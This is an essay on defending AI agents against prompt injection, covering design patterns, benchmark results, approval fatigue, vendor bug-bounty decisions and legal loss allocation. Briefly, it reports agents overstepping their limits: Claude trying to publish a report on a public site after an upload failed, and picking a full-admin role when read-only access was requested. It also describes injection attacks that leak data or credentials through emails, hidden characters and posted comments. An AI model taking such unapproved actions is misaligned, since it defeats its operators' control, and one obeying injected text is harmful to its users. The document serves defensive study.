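OpenAI applied the same reasoning to agents in March 2026. It described a customer-service worker, human or AI, who can give refunds and gift cards when a delivery is late or a product breaks. The worker acts for the company but deals with outsiders, some of whom falsely claim that a refund never arrived or threaten harm if they don't get one. The company gives the worker rules but expects some customers to mislead the worker, so it relies on ordinary software, which customers can't persuade, to cap refunds and flag possible phishing.

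OpenAI recommends that anyone who connects a model to other systems ask what controls a human in the same job should have, and build those. This is practical advice, because most companies have already decided how much a new clerk may refund. A deployer should have a reason for giving its agent more power than the clerk has. The advice also suits OpenAI, since it makes its customers responsible for part of preventing harm. However, OpenAI says it uses the same approach in ChatGPT.

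One of its methods is source and sink analysis. A source is any way for an outsider to influence the agent, and a sink is any ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. The employee-data attack needed both an inbox that anyone could write to (the source) and the power to contact any web address (the sink). A deployer can list an agent's sources and sinks and block the paths between them without guessing what an attacker will write.

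Safe Url guards against one common way for an agent to leak data, which is to open a web address that carries information to the site receiving it. In an example from OpenAI's help page, a link to a car search reveals that the user lives in London. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the check compares the exact address with an index of public addresses, compiled by a crawler with no access to anyone's conversations. The agent can open an indexed address automatically, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning.

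OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites insufficient because a trusted site can redirect the agent to an untrusted one, and a strict list would raise many false alarms. If the agent put the employee's name and home address into the link, the exact-address check should have caught the employee-data attack, because such a link was unlikely to be in a public index.

The check doesn't show that a page is honest or that the agent will handle it sensibly. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* also warns that limited leaks would remain possible even with further restrictions. It adds that some developers at OpenAI might not know about the check and might leave it out of their products.

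### Lowering an agent's privileges when it reads

David C recommends a more general rule to designers, which came out of a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger who emails a company can't open its payroll records, so an agent reading the email shouldn't be able to either. The stranger may still deceive the agent, but won't gain any extra access by doing so.

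Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, connect such defences with a security model that Biba published in 1977. In that model, a program that reads untrustworthy data can no longer change anything more trustworthy than that data.

Applied strictly, the rule prevents a lot of useful work. A customer can't issue their own refund, so an agent that has read the customer's complaint can't issue one either. A person or a fixed program has to issue it. The rule also requires the system to know who wrote the text. Narisetty and colleagues point out that designers usually treat whatever the user enters as trusted, even though the user may have pasted in a stranger's words. If a system had treated the emails to FACC as coming from the chief executive, it would have kept the chief executive's privileges while reading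 them.

### What the secure designs give up

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that restrict what an agent can do, so that untrusted text it has read cannot trigger a harmful action.

| Design | How it works | What deceptive text can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Affect the choice, if it is in the request itself | The agent handles only requests its designer foresaw |
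| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Change the content of a planned action | The agent can't add a step because of something it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified | Some tasks don't divide this way |
| Dual model | One model has tools but never sees outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt the text that the second model produces | The first model has to plan without seeing what it handles |
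| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and sends outside text to models without tools | Change the data that the program handles | The program has to anticipate every step |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request once the model has acted on it | Influence the first action | Later answers can't draw on the request's details |

CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, uses the code-then-execute design. Suppose the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss. One model writes a short program that reads the calendar, has another model format the entries, and emails the result to the boss. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may read it. The software checks this record against a policy before any tool acts. A malicious calendar entry can't add a recipient,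 but it can still change the message the boss receives.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark while under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. The protected agent used almost three times as much text, which raises the running cost, and CaMeL's designers showed that some information could still leak indirectly.

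Many businesses would accept a seven-point loss. But *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan along the way. All 60 of *AgentDyn*'s own tasks, which cover shopping, software projects and daily life, require this. They also contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. The table shows the results for agents built on GPT-4o.

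| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter, which allows only tools that the task seems to need | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent, which applies changeable rules to each tool | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, which makes a plan but can approve changes to it | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
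| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the three other models in the main comparison, so GPT-4o's age doesn't explain the result. The test was somewhat unfair, though, because Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, and CaMeL relies on the user to approve actions that depend on untrusted text. The 77% and the 0% are for different kinds of work, so it is useful for a deployer to know whether its agent's work can be planned before the agent reads anything from outside.

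These attacks weren't adaptive, but Narisetty and colleagues did try an attack designed to get round Progent. Progent had cut the success rate of ordinary attacks on a small model from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adjusted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. That is encouraging, but the adjusted attack did worse than the ordinary ones, so it may simply have been poor. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many calls to the model. The researchers work for a company that is building security tools of this type.

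### Paying an emailed invoice

Suppose an email that appears to come from a regular supplier contains an $8,400 invoice and says the supplier has changed banks. Under good staff controls, a clerk compares the invoice with the purchase order, notices the new account and phones the supplier on the number in the company's records. A colleague who can see the order and the result of the call then releases the payment.

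Li and colleagues give the example of paying a bill from a file, a task that an agent can plan in advance. The agent reads the file, then sends the money. If the system holds the agent to this plan, the bill can't make it forward the user's mailbox as well. But the bill can still supply the fraudster's account number, which is enough for the fraud to work.

A safer system takes the supplier's account number from the company's records, which the email can't change. A model without tools reads the invoice number and the amount. Ordinary software then finds the matching order and pays the account on record if the amounts agree.

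| Danger | Control around staff | Control around an agent |
|---|---|---|
| The email asks for something besides payment | The clerk has no access to unrelated systems | The plan contains only reading and paying |
| The account is false | The clerk phones the supplier | Software uses the account on record, and a person phones before changing it |
| The amount is inflated | The clerk checks the purchase order | Software makes the same check |
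| The deception succeeds anyway | A second person and a payment limit | A person approves large payments, and software caps the daily total |

A supplier that really has changed banks has to wait for a phone call, which is the main drawback. But the call provides the outside evidence that was missing from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund example. Neither version stops a dishonest supplier from billing for goods that someone has falsely recorded as delivered.

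This design also leaves the model with little to decide. A company might prefer an agent that reads the supplier's explanation, updates the account and pays in a single step, because that would save staff time most days. If a forged invoice then gets through, the model was fooled, but the company had also removed the check that would have caught it.

### What people do with approval prompts

Several of these controls end by asking a person for approval. People who have to approve too much stop paying attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. The idea comes from older work on security warnings. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them. In its own 18 interviews and survey of 115 software practitioners, people's scrutiny of agents varied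 with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't show that people approve without looking. Better evidence comes from a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers, in which the company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

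Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts, as expected if people get used to approving. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about five out of six testers approved the command even early on. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

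People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants had to approve each action, some relied on a model's review, and others first wrote standing rules to allow, ask about or block each type of action.

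Yan's figures imply that people who judged every action blocked roughly 60% of the excessive ones. More than a third of the actions they saw were excessive, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Real attacks on an office assistant are also rare, so Anthropic's lower figure may be the better guide, even though the test setting was artificial.

Seeing fewer prompts didn't make Yan's participants more careful. Those who wrote rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for those who judged every action, but they blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent acted. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel protected, as some employees felt after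 seeing a phishing lesson, but the experiment didn't test this.

The information in a prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files. A prompt that only asks whether to allow an action is little help with the forged invoice. A prompt that shows that the account differs from the supplier's usual one gives the user a reason to stop, provided the software gets this information from the company's records and not from the email.

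A deployer can also reduce the number of decisions that need a person by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can't reach anything important. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that automatically allowing actions inside a sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%. The protection then depends on whether someone has set the sandbox's boundaries correctly.

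Automated review also helps, though it can fail for the same reasons as the agent it checks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents in 72 prompt injection scenarios. Automatic review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lowered the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0% to 5.8%. No attack succeeded against the Claude models with Anthropic's automatic review on, but only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so most of Claude's protection in that test came from the model.

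### Who takes the blame for an approval

If a user approves a harmful action, the company can blame the user for approving it. Elish (2019) warns against settling responsibility that way in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a person who takes the blame for an automated system protects the technology and its designers.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. Early newspaper reports blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, cut corners on maintenance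 and tolerated filters that kept clogging.

An approval prompt can put a user in the same position. The company that designs the agent decides how often it asks, what the screen shows and what happens if nobody answers. The user only clicks, often while doing something else. If about 86% of paid testers approve a clearly dangerous command, then by the substitution test that James Reason proposed for staff, one user's approval of a similar command is weak evidence that the user is at fault, and stronger evidence that a company was at fault for relying on the prompt as its main protection.

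Elish's argument applies when a person has formal control but lacks the information, time or power to use it, so it doesn't excuse every approval. Suppose a user sees only one prompt that day, and it states plainly that the supplier's account has changed and nobody has phoned to check. If the user approves the payment anyway, they have ignored a real chance to stop the fraud.

### Where an agent differs from a clerk

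OpenAI's advice to copy the controls placed on human workers works less well when a control depends on human speed. A clerk who can refund $50 at a time and handles 40 claims a day can lose at most $2,000 a day. An agent with the same limit that handles 10,000 claims could lose $500,000 before anyone looks at the accounts. A deployer therefore needs a cap on total refunds as well as on each one, and something that stops the agent when refunds suddenly rise.

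Using many copies of one model also weakens two-person approval, because an agent that checks another copy's work shares its weaknesses. Deployers can reduce this risk by giving the checker different evidence, such as the purchase order without the email, because a persuasive email can't influence a checker that never reads it.

In other ways an agent is easier to control than a clerk. A company can remove an agent's access to payments while it reads an email and restore that access for the next task. It can also delete the email from what the model sees before the model takes its next step, but it cannot make a clerk forget a conversation. Software also applies a two-person rule every time, whereas FACC had the rule but mostly did not enforce it.

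Agents look for ways around obstacles even when nobody is deceiving them. In one case Anthropic describes, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control. The automated check blocked both actions. If a deployer only tells an agent to respect a limit, that instruction offers much the same protection as FACC's written rule did.

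The hardest attacks to limit use only actions that the agent is allowed to take. Narisetty and colleagues leave open whether such an attack could get past the controls they studied. Staff controls have the same gap, since every transfer at FACC had valid codes. But a clerk who follows the rules may still mention to a colleague that a request seems odd, and that sometimes exposes a fraud that no rule covers. An agent working alone can't do this unless the deployer gives it a way to raise concerns with a person.

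Some harm involves no action by the agent. If a manager asks an agent to compare three suppliers, a misleading web page can slant the agent's summary, and the manager may then sign a bad contract. CaMeL is explicitly not designed to prevent this kind of harm. A payment limit won't prevent it either if the manager has the authority to sign, so the manager would have to check the supplier another way, for example by phoning its existing customers.

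## How AI companies classify reports of manipulated agents

When a researcher finds that an email or a web page can make an agent act against its user's interests, the company behind the agent has to decide whether the report describes a flaw in its product. Software companies have a routine for handling such reports. The researcher reports the problem privately, and staff check it against the company's disclosure policy, which lists the products and kinds of problem the company wants to hear about. If the policy covers the problem, they try to reproduce it and rate its severity, often from 0 to 10. Some companies also pay the researcher through a bug bounty programme. The company then repairs the product. It may also obtain a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue, and publish an advisory telling customers which versions are affected and what to do.

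When staff judge a report out of scope, the company usually closes it and leaves the product unchanged. Any protection then has to come from customers, who may never learn that anyone reported a problem. The decision therefore largely determines who has to act next, though not who was at fault or legally liable.

### What 264 companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 companies that build AI products handle reports of manipulated agents. They chose the companies from lists kept by the market research firm Gartner, then looked for each company's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They recorded which AI problems the policies accepted or excluded, and used archived copies to trace changes since 2018.

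Ninety-six of the companies (36%) had no public way to report a flaw, while 40% paid for reports. Only 18% mentioned AI problems, but 48% of the companies that provide models did. The table shows how often policies put some of these problems in or out of scope.

| Problem, as the policy names it | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a private model) | 9 | 1 |
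| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

The categories overlap. If an email makes an agent send private files to a stranger, a researcher could report it as prompt injection or as unauthorised access to data. Four policies excluded prompt injection and none excluded unauthorised access, so the category the researcher chooses may affect whether the company accepts the report.

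Policies excluded jailbreaks in 8 of 11 mentions. Google excluded them partly because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, which is a sensible reason to treat it differently from prompt injection, where the user is the victim. Google also said that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible, but companies could use the same reason to avoid dealing with prompt injection if the National Cyber Security Centre is right that nobody can remove that risk. For AI problems in general, eight companies excluded reports that showed too little impact, seven excluded what they considered expected behaviour, and five excluded results that researchers couldn't reliably reproduce.

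The paper's title comes from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which sound less dismissive in full. An abuse risk is a feature that people can misuse, as when someone floods Google Maps with fake reviews. Google writes that such risks are "often inherent to product features" and that the features therefore need protections against large-scale misuse. It was explaining why it might keep a feature, not refusing to protect it. Under a March 2025 copy of the rules, Google also accepted reports of prompt injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account.

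Piao and colleagues interpret this and similar statements more harshly, concluding that companies may be selling products they admit they can never fix, at least directly. OpenAI's wording supports this conclusion better than Google's does. OpenAI called model security issues unsuitable for bug bounties because they are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

The counts are small, so the percentages could change a good deal if a few companies changed their policies. Policies are also an imperfect guide to what companies do. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a policy that didn't mention AI, but it patched a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code.

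### Why Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and Google left Gemini alone

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. AI CERTs' *Microsoft Copilot Flaws Challenge Enterprise Security* describes how a malicious email could make Copilot leak company data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which is numbered CVE-2025-32711. TechVerda's *Microsoft Copilot's Security Glitches* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

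Four months later, Google declined to change how its Gemini assistant handles hidden text. Viktor Markopoulos, of the security company FireTail, had tested Gemini with characters that are invisible on screen but still reach the model. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* describes one test in which the characters were hidden in a calendar invitation. The invitation looked ordinary, but Gemini told the recipient that someone else had organised the meeting. This happened even if the recipient hadn't accepted the invitation.

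According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that acting on it "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* and Android Authority reported that Google was leaving responsibility with the user. Google did not say this in the quoted remarks, but its decision not to fix the issue did leave users to protect themselves.

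Google was right that a person would still have to believe the false organiser and act on it, but the claim that a fix wouldn't help is much less convincing. BGR reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude all resisted the hidden text, which suggests that Google could have done something about it. The user was also worse off than someone reading an ordinary phishing email, because a careful person might ask Gemini who sent a strange invitation and get the attacker's answer from their own assistant.

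Both attacks used text from a stranger, but EchoLeak took data, while the other only made Gemini repeat something false. Microsoft makes a similar distinction within its own products. Under its published severity guide, it assesses a prompt injection by its security impact. According to TecnetOne, Microsoft rejected four Copilot reports from the engineer John Russell, including one about prompt injections that exposed the system prompt. Learning an assistant's instructions may help an attacker, but it doesn't by itself harm a customer.

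That line is practical because staff can more easily check whether data left an account than predict what a user will believe. But it is a poor guide to the size of the loss. An assistant that tells its user the wrong sender for a payment request could contribute to a loss like FACC's without leaking anything.

### Three rewards and no advisories

The security engineer Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University manipulated three AI agents into revealing credentials, such as the keys programs use to log in to other services. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot agent. All three work on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it, and read text that outsiders can post.

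All three companies confirmed the problem and paid for the report. Lyons (2026) reports in The Register article *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that Anthropic paid $100 in November 2025, Google paid $1,337, and GitHub paid $500 in March 2026. None of them obtained a CVE number, published an advisory, or answered The Register's questions.

The companies paid for reports of the flaw but classified it differently. Anthropic rated it critical, at 9.4 out of 10, yet paid a reward of only $100. GitHub first called it a known issue that it could not reproduce. It later classed the flaw as a known architectural limitation and told the researchers that their work had "sparked some great internal discussions", according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

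The fixes were also limited. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had added protective instructions to the system prompt but left the agent with the same tools. Anthropic had blocked one tool, but Guan thought it should have allowed only the tools a security reviewer needs. Guan reasonably suspects that a modified attack would still work against Anthropic's agent, but did not try a full attack after the fix.

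Anthropic also added a warning to its documentation that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only changes from trusted people. Anthropic recommends that a person approve outside contributors' changes before the tool runs. Someone installing the tool for the first time might well read this, but a company that had installed it months earlier had little reason to look at the documentation again. The advice also limits the tool's usefulness, because a company probably wants a security review most when it doesn't know who wrote the code.

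Guan knows that some customers have set their systems to stay on an old version. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* explains that the software companies use to scan for known flaws won't flag that version if the flaw has no CVE number. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak on its own servers for every Copilot customer at once. Some users of the coding agents had to update or reconfigure their own setups, so they needed a public notice more than Copilot's customers did.

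Finding the right company to report to can take weeks. The security company Tenable found that a file's name could carry a prompt injection into Copilot Chat, a programming assistant. It contacted GitHub on 9 July 2025, and GitHub directed it to a reporting platform that Tenable said it could not use. Tenable eventually found instructions for reporting to Microsoft, which opened a case on 6 August. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, the vendor decided that this was not a security issue because the Workspace Trust feature should prevent it. That feature asks programmers whether they trust the files in a folder, so a programmer who clicked "yes" would have taken on the risk, probably without thinking about file names.

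Piao and colleagues recommend that companies that build on another developer's model either forward reports to that developer or tell researchers which models they use. Tenable's experience suggests that this would help even when the two companies have the same owner.

### What companies pay for now

Several large companies have written rules specifically for manipulated agents. OpenAI had told researchers that model problems didn't suit a bug bounty, but it now runs one for safety problems. The program covers attacks in which a third party's text reliably makes a victim's agent leak data or do something harmful. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes the rules Google introduced in October 2025. GitHub has separate rules for Copilot.

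| Company | What can earn a reward | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A third party's text hijacks a victim's agent at least 50% of the time | Jailbreaks |
| Google | An attack changes a victim's account or data, or leaks sensitive information without approval | Prompt injections and jailbreaks that affect only content |
| GitHub | A prompt injection causes an unauthorised action or exposes another customer's data | Proof only that outside text can influence Copilot's output |
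| Microsoft | A prompt injection has a specific security impact | Attacks that affect only the attacker |

The entry on jailbreaks at OpenAI comes from Gend's *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty*, and Microsoft's exclusion comes from a December 2025 copy of its bounty rules.

Google's rules show that the label can be misleading. SecurityWeek reports that Google excludes prompt injection from its bounty program because it considers bounties the wrong way to deal with content problems. But OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two prompt injections among the attacks that qualify. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. Google pays for an attack that unlocks a door, whatever technique it uses, and by the same reasoning does not pay for one that only produces a false answer.

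OpenAI's 50% threshold makes reports easier to check, since a model may do something odd once and never again. The employee-data email, which worked in 50% of attempts, would only just have qualified. But the threshold is far too high as a measure of danger. An attack that works 10% of the time would be more than 99% likely to succeed at least once against 50 employees' agents, if the attempts were independent. OpenAI may still fix flaws it doesn't reward, but researchers have less reason to look for them.

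### Whether prompt injection is the flaw

Joseph Thacker, who earns rewards for finding flaws in AI products, thinks companies are right to look at the effect of the manipulation. He argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that about 95% of the time, prompt injection is only how an attacker reaches the real flaw, which is something the product lets the model do.

Thacker's example is an assistant that summarises email. A stranger's message could make it leak the summary in at least three ways: by loading an image automatically from the attacker's site, emailing the attacker, or sending a request to a web address. The deception is almost the same each time, but the fixes are different, and none depends on the model recognising the deception. The developer can block images from unknown sites, require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything, and let it open only addresses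 that the user supplied.

Thacker advises researchers to name their reports after the attack's effect, such as sending email without permission. Companies that see "prompt injection" in several reports tend to treat them as duplicates and pay for only one. This has cost Thacker money, so Thacker has an obvious interest in the argument, but companies that merge the reports may also fix one problem and overlook the others.

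The remaining 5% are cases where the model's judgement is the product. Thacker describes an agent that reads security logs and raises alarms. If an attacker can write a log entry that makes the agent ignore a real intrusion, restricting its tools will not help, and having a person check every log would defeat the agent's purpose. Thacker accepts that prompt injection is itself a vulnerability in such cases, which companies can reduce but may have to tolerate.

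The 95% figure is Thacker's impression from bug hunting, and the true share depends on what people use agents for. A misleading web page that slants an agent's comparison of suppliers is one of the exceptions, because the harm comes from advice a person follows. Such cases will become more common if companies hand more decisions to agents. Thacker's fix for outgoing email relies on users noticing what is wrong with a message before they approve it, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command.

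Thacker's argument does not excuse Google's decision about Gemini. The product passed the model characters that it didn't show the user, and a developer could remove or display those characters without making the model more resistant to manipulation. The argument also doesn't excuse giving an agent that reads strangers' comments access to credentials. Guan calls the injected text "context that the agent is designed to process" and puts the fault in the tools and credentials that the companies placed beside it. "Expected behaviour" may accurately describe a model that accepts what it reads, but it doesn't cover everything a company built around the model.

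Critics object more to the consequences of the label than to its accuracy. The Next Web points out that an attacker who steals a credential through prompt injection can do the same damage as one who uses an ordinary software flaw. If the agent's developer treats such attacks as expected, its customers have to pay for extra monitoring and approvals, and for any resulting theft. The Next Web also writes that attackers are already exploiting flaws of this kind, though the three coding-agent attacks it describes were researchers' demonstrations.

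The companies can fairly reply that they can't promise a complete fix, and that publishing an advisory for every sentence that misleads a model would make the important ones hard to find. But a company can warn customers about a problem it doesn't know how to solve. GitHub could have called the flaw an architectural limitation and still published which versions exposed credentials and which settings reduced the risk.

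### Borrowing the division of labour from cloud computing

Some critics want a standing agreement on who is responsible for what. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* proposes copying the one that cloud computing companies reached with their customers. When businesses first moved their data onto rented servers, it was unclear who was responsible for a breach. Now the provider secures the buildings, machines and underlying software, and the customer secures its own data, accounts and settings. The more of the system the provider runs, the more it has to secure.

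The proposal sorts AI products into three groups on the same principle. For a finished chatbot or assistant, the vendor secures the product, and the customer is responsible for who uses it and what data they enter. For AI browsers and assistants that accept add-ons, the vendor has to enforce permissions and isolate risky actions, while the customer vets the add-ons. When a company builds its own agent on someone else's model, the company is responsible for the design and the flow of data, and the model's provider is responsible for the model and its safeguards.

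The proposal comes from the security industry. Its author's company looks for flaws in AI tools, and the author complains that vendors almost always dismissed the company's reports as somebody else's problem. Such a company benefits when vendors accept more reports, while vendors benefit from accepting fewer. Deliverance AI's view that a bank remains accountable for its agent is an example of how vendors might draw the boundary.

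The scheme gives a sensible answer for the coding agents. Anthropic would be responsible for giving a review tool more power than it needed, and a customer who read the warning and still ran the tool on strangers' code would be responsible for that choice. The scheme works less well for the employee-data email. ChatGPT was a finished product, so the customer would be responsible for the data that went into it, but a stranger wrote the email that caused the harm. The scheme needs a rule for text that neither the vendor nor the customer wrote, since that is the text that matters most in prompt injection.

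Cloud customers can also check their part of the work. A business can look up whether its files are open to the public, change the setting and test the result. But a business using an AI agent has no way to look up how readily the model accepts a false payment approval, and can't retrain the model if it does so too readily. A vendor that wanted customers to share the responsibility would have to publish failure rates for the kinds of task they use the agent for, and tell them when an update changed those rates. It would also have to issue advisories, since customers can't be expected to replace a version of a coding agent that leaked credentials if nobody has told them about the leak.

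## Who bears the loss: courts, regulators and payment rules

When a vendor closes a report as out of scope, its customers have to protect themselves, but a court or regulator could still make the vendor pay for the harm. Most of the law on losses from deception deals with people who were deceived. One of the strictest rules in that law followed a scandal over telephone records.

### The Hewlett-Packard affair and the 2007 order

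In 2006 the computer maker Hewlett-Packard was trying to find out which of its directors was leaking to the press, and investigators working for it posed as directors and journalists to get their phone records from telephone companies. The company's chair, Patricia Dunn, resigned over the affair, and Hewlett-Packard paid $14.5 million to settle a civil case with California. Congress then made this kind of pretexting a federal crime, punishable by fines and imprisonment.

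That law punished the people who lied to telephone companies. In April 2007 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, warned the companies in *Implementation of the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (2007) that if a pretexter obtained a customer's records, the commission "will infer" that the company had not protected the records well enough. The company then has to show that its precautions were reasonable, given the threat from pretexting and the sensitivity of the records. If it can't, the commission may fine it.

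The order also required callers to give a password before staff could disclose call records over the phone. Without one, staff could only send the records to the address on file or call the customer back on the number on file. Some companies wanted a safe harbour, meaning immunity for any company that followed set security guidelines. The FCC refused because a company could then follow the guidelines, behave egregiously in other ways and still escape a penalty.

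One successful deception is much stronger evidence of carelessness in a company that faces few attempts than in one that faces many. Suppose a careful company stops 99% of attempts and a careless one stops 80%. If each faces a single attempt, a success is 20 times as likely at the careless company. If each faces 300, the careful company has about a 95% chance of failing at least once and the careless one is almost certain to, so a single leak is weak evidence of which kind of company it came from. A fair result therefore depends on giving the company a chance to explain itself. It makes sense to ask the company, since it knows what precautions it took and the customer doesn't.

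### When a thief sends the payment

US law on business payments also assigns losses according to the precautions taken. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, makes a bank bear the loss if it carries out a payment its customer never authorised. The bank can shift the loss to the customer if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The customer can shift the loss back by proving that the thief did not gain access through the customer's people or systems.

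The First Circuit's *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012) concerned thefts from a small builder in Maine. Over seven days in May 2009, thieves used an employee's password and the answers to her security questions to order six payments totalling $588,851. The bank's software gave the first payment a risk score of 790 out of 1,000, although Patco's payments usually scored between 10 and 214. Nobody at the bank looked at the scores or phoned Patco.

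The bank had also lowered the amount that triggered the security questions from $100,000 to $1. Customers then had to type their answers for every payment, which gave spying software more chances to record them. The appeals court held that these failures, taken together, made the procedure commercially unreasonable. It sent the case back to the lower court without awarding Patco the $345,444 still missing, and left open what duties Patco might have had.

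A bank can lose in court even if its security procedure was reasonable. In January 2009 a vice president at Experi-Metal, a Michigan manufacturer, forwarded a phishing email to the company's controller, who entered his login details on a fake bank site. Within about six and a half hours, a thief had ordered more than 90 payments worth $1.9 million and run up a $5 million overdraft in an account that normally held nothing.

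In *Experi-Metal, Inc. v. Comerica Bank* (E.D. Mich. 2011), the judge had already found the bank's security procedure reasonable and accepted that the thief got the login details from an Experi-Metal employee. The bank still had to prove good faith, which includes observing reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. It lost the case, over roughly $560,000 in unrecovered funds, because it offered no adequate evidence of what those standards required. The judge was also inclined to think that a bank dealing fairly with its customer would have stopped the payments sooner.

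### When the company sends the money itself

A company has much less protection if its own staff send the money. In October 2018 Studco, a metal fabricator in New York State, received an email that seemed to come from its steel supplier and gave new bank details. The sender's address ended in .net instead of the supplier's .com, and the new account was at a local credit union in Virginia, although the supplier was in Ohio. Studco sent four payments totalling $558,868.71 without checking the details, and later had to pay the supplier again.

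In *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025), the Fourth Circuit reversed a trial court's order that the credit union repay the money. The trial court had ruled against the credit union because its software had flagged that the account belonged to someone other than the named recipient. Under Article 4A, however, a bank that receives a payment may rely on the account number unless it actually knows that the name and number belong to different people. The credit union didn't know this because nobody there had read the warnings. According to the official commentary on Article 4A, it is fair to put the loss on whoever dealt with the impostor and supplied the wrong number.

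A buyer who pays an impostor may still owe the seller. In the Sixth Circuit case *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), one dealer had sold another twenty Ford Explorers for about $736,225. A hacker got into the seller's email and sent the buyer false payment instructions. According to *Nigerians Phish a B2B Transaction & Steal $736k. Who Bears the Loss?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the trial court found both dealers negligent, the seller for failing to secure its email better and act sooner, and the buyer for failing to check who was sending the instructions.

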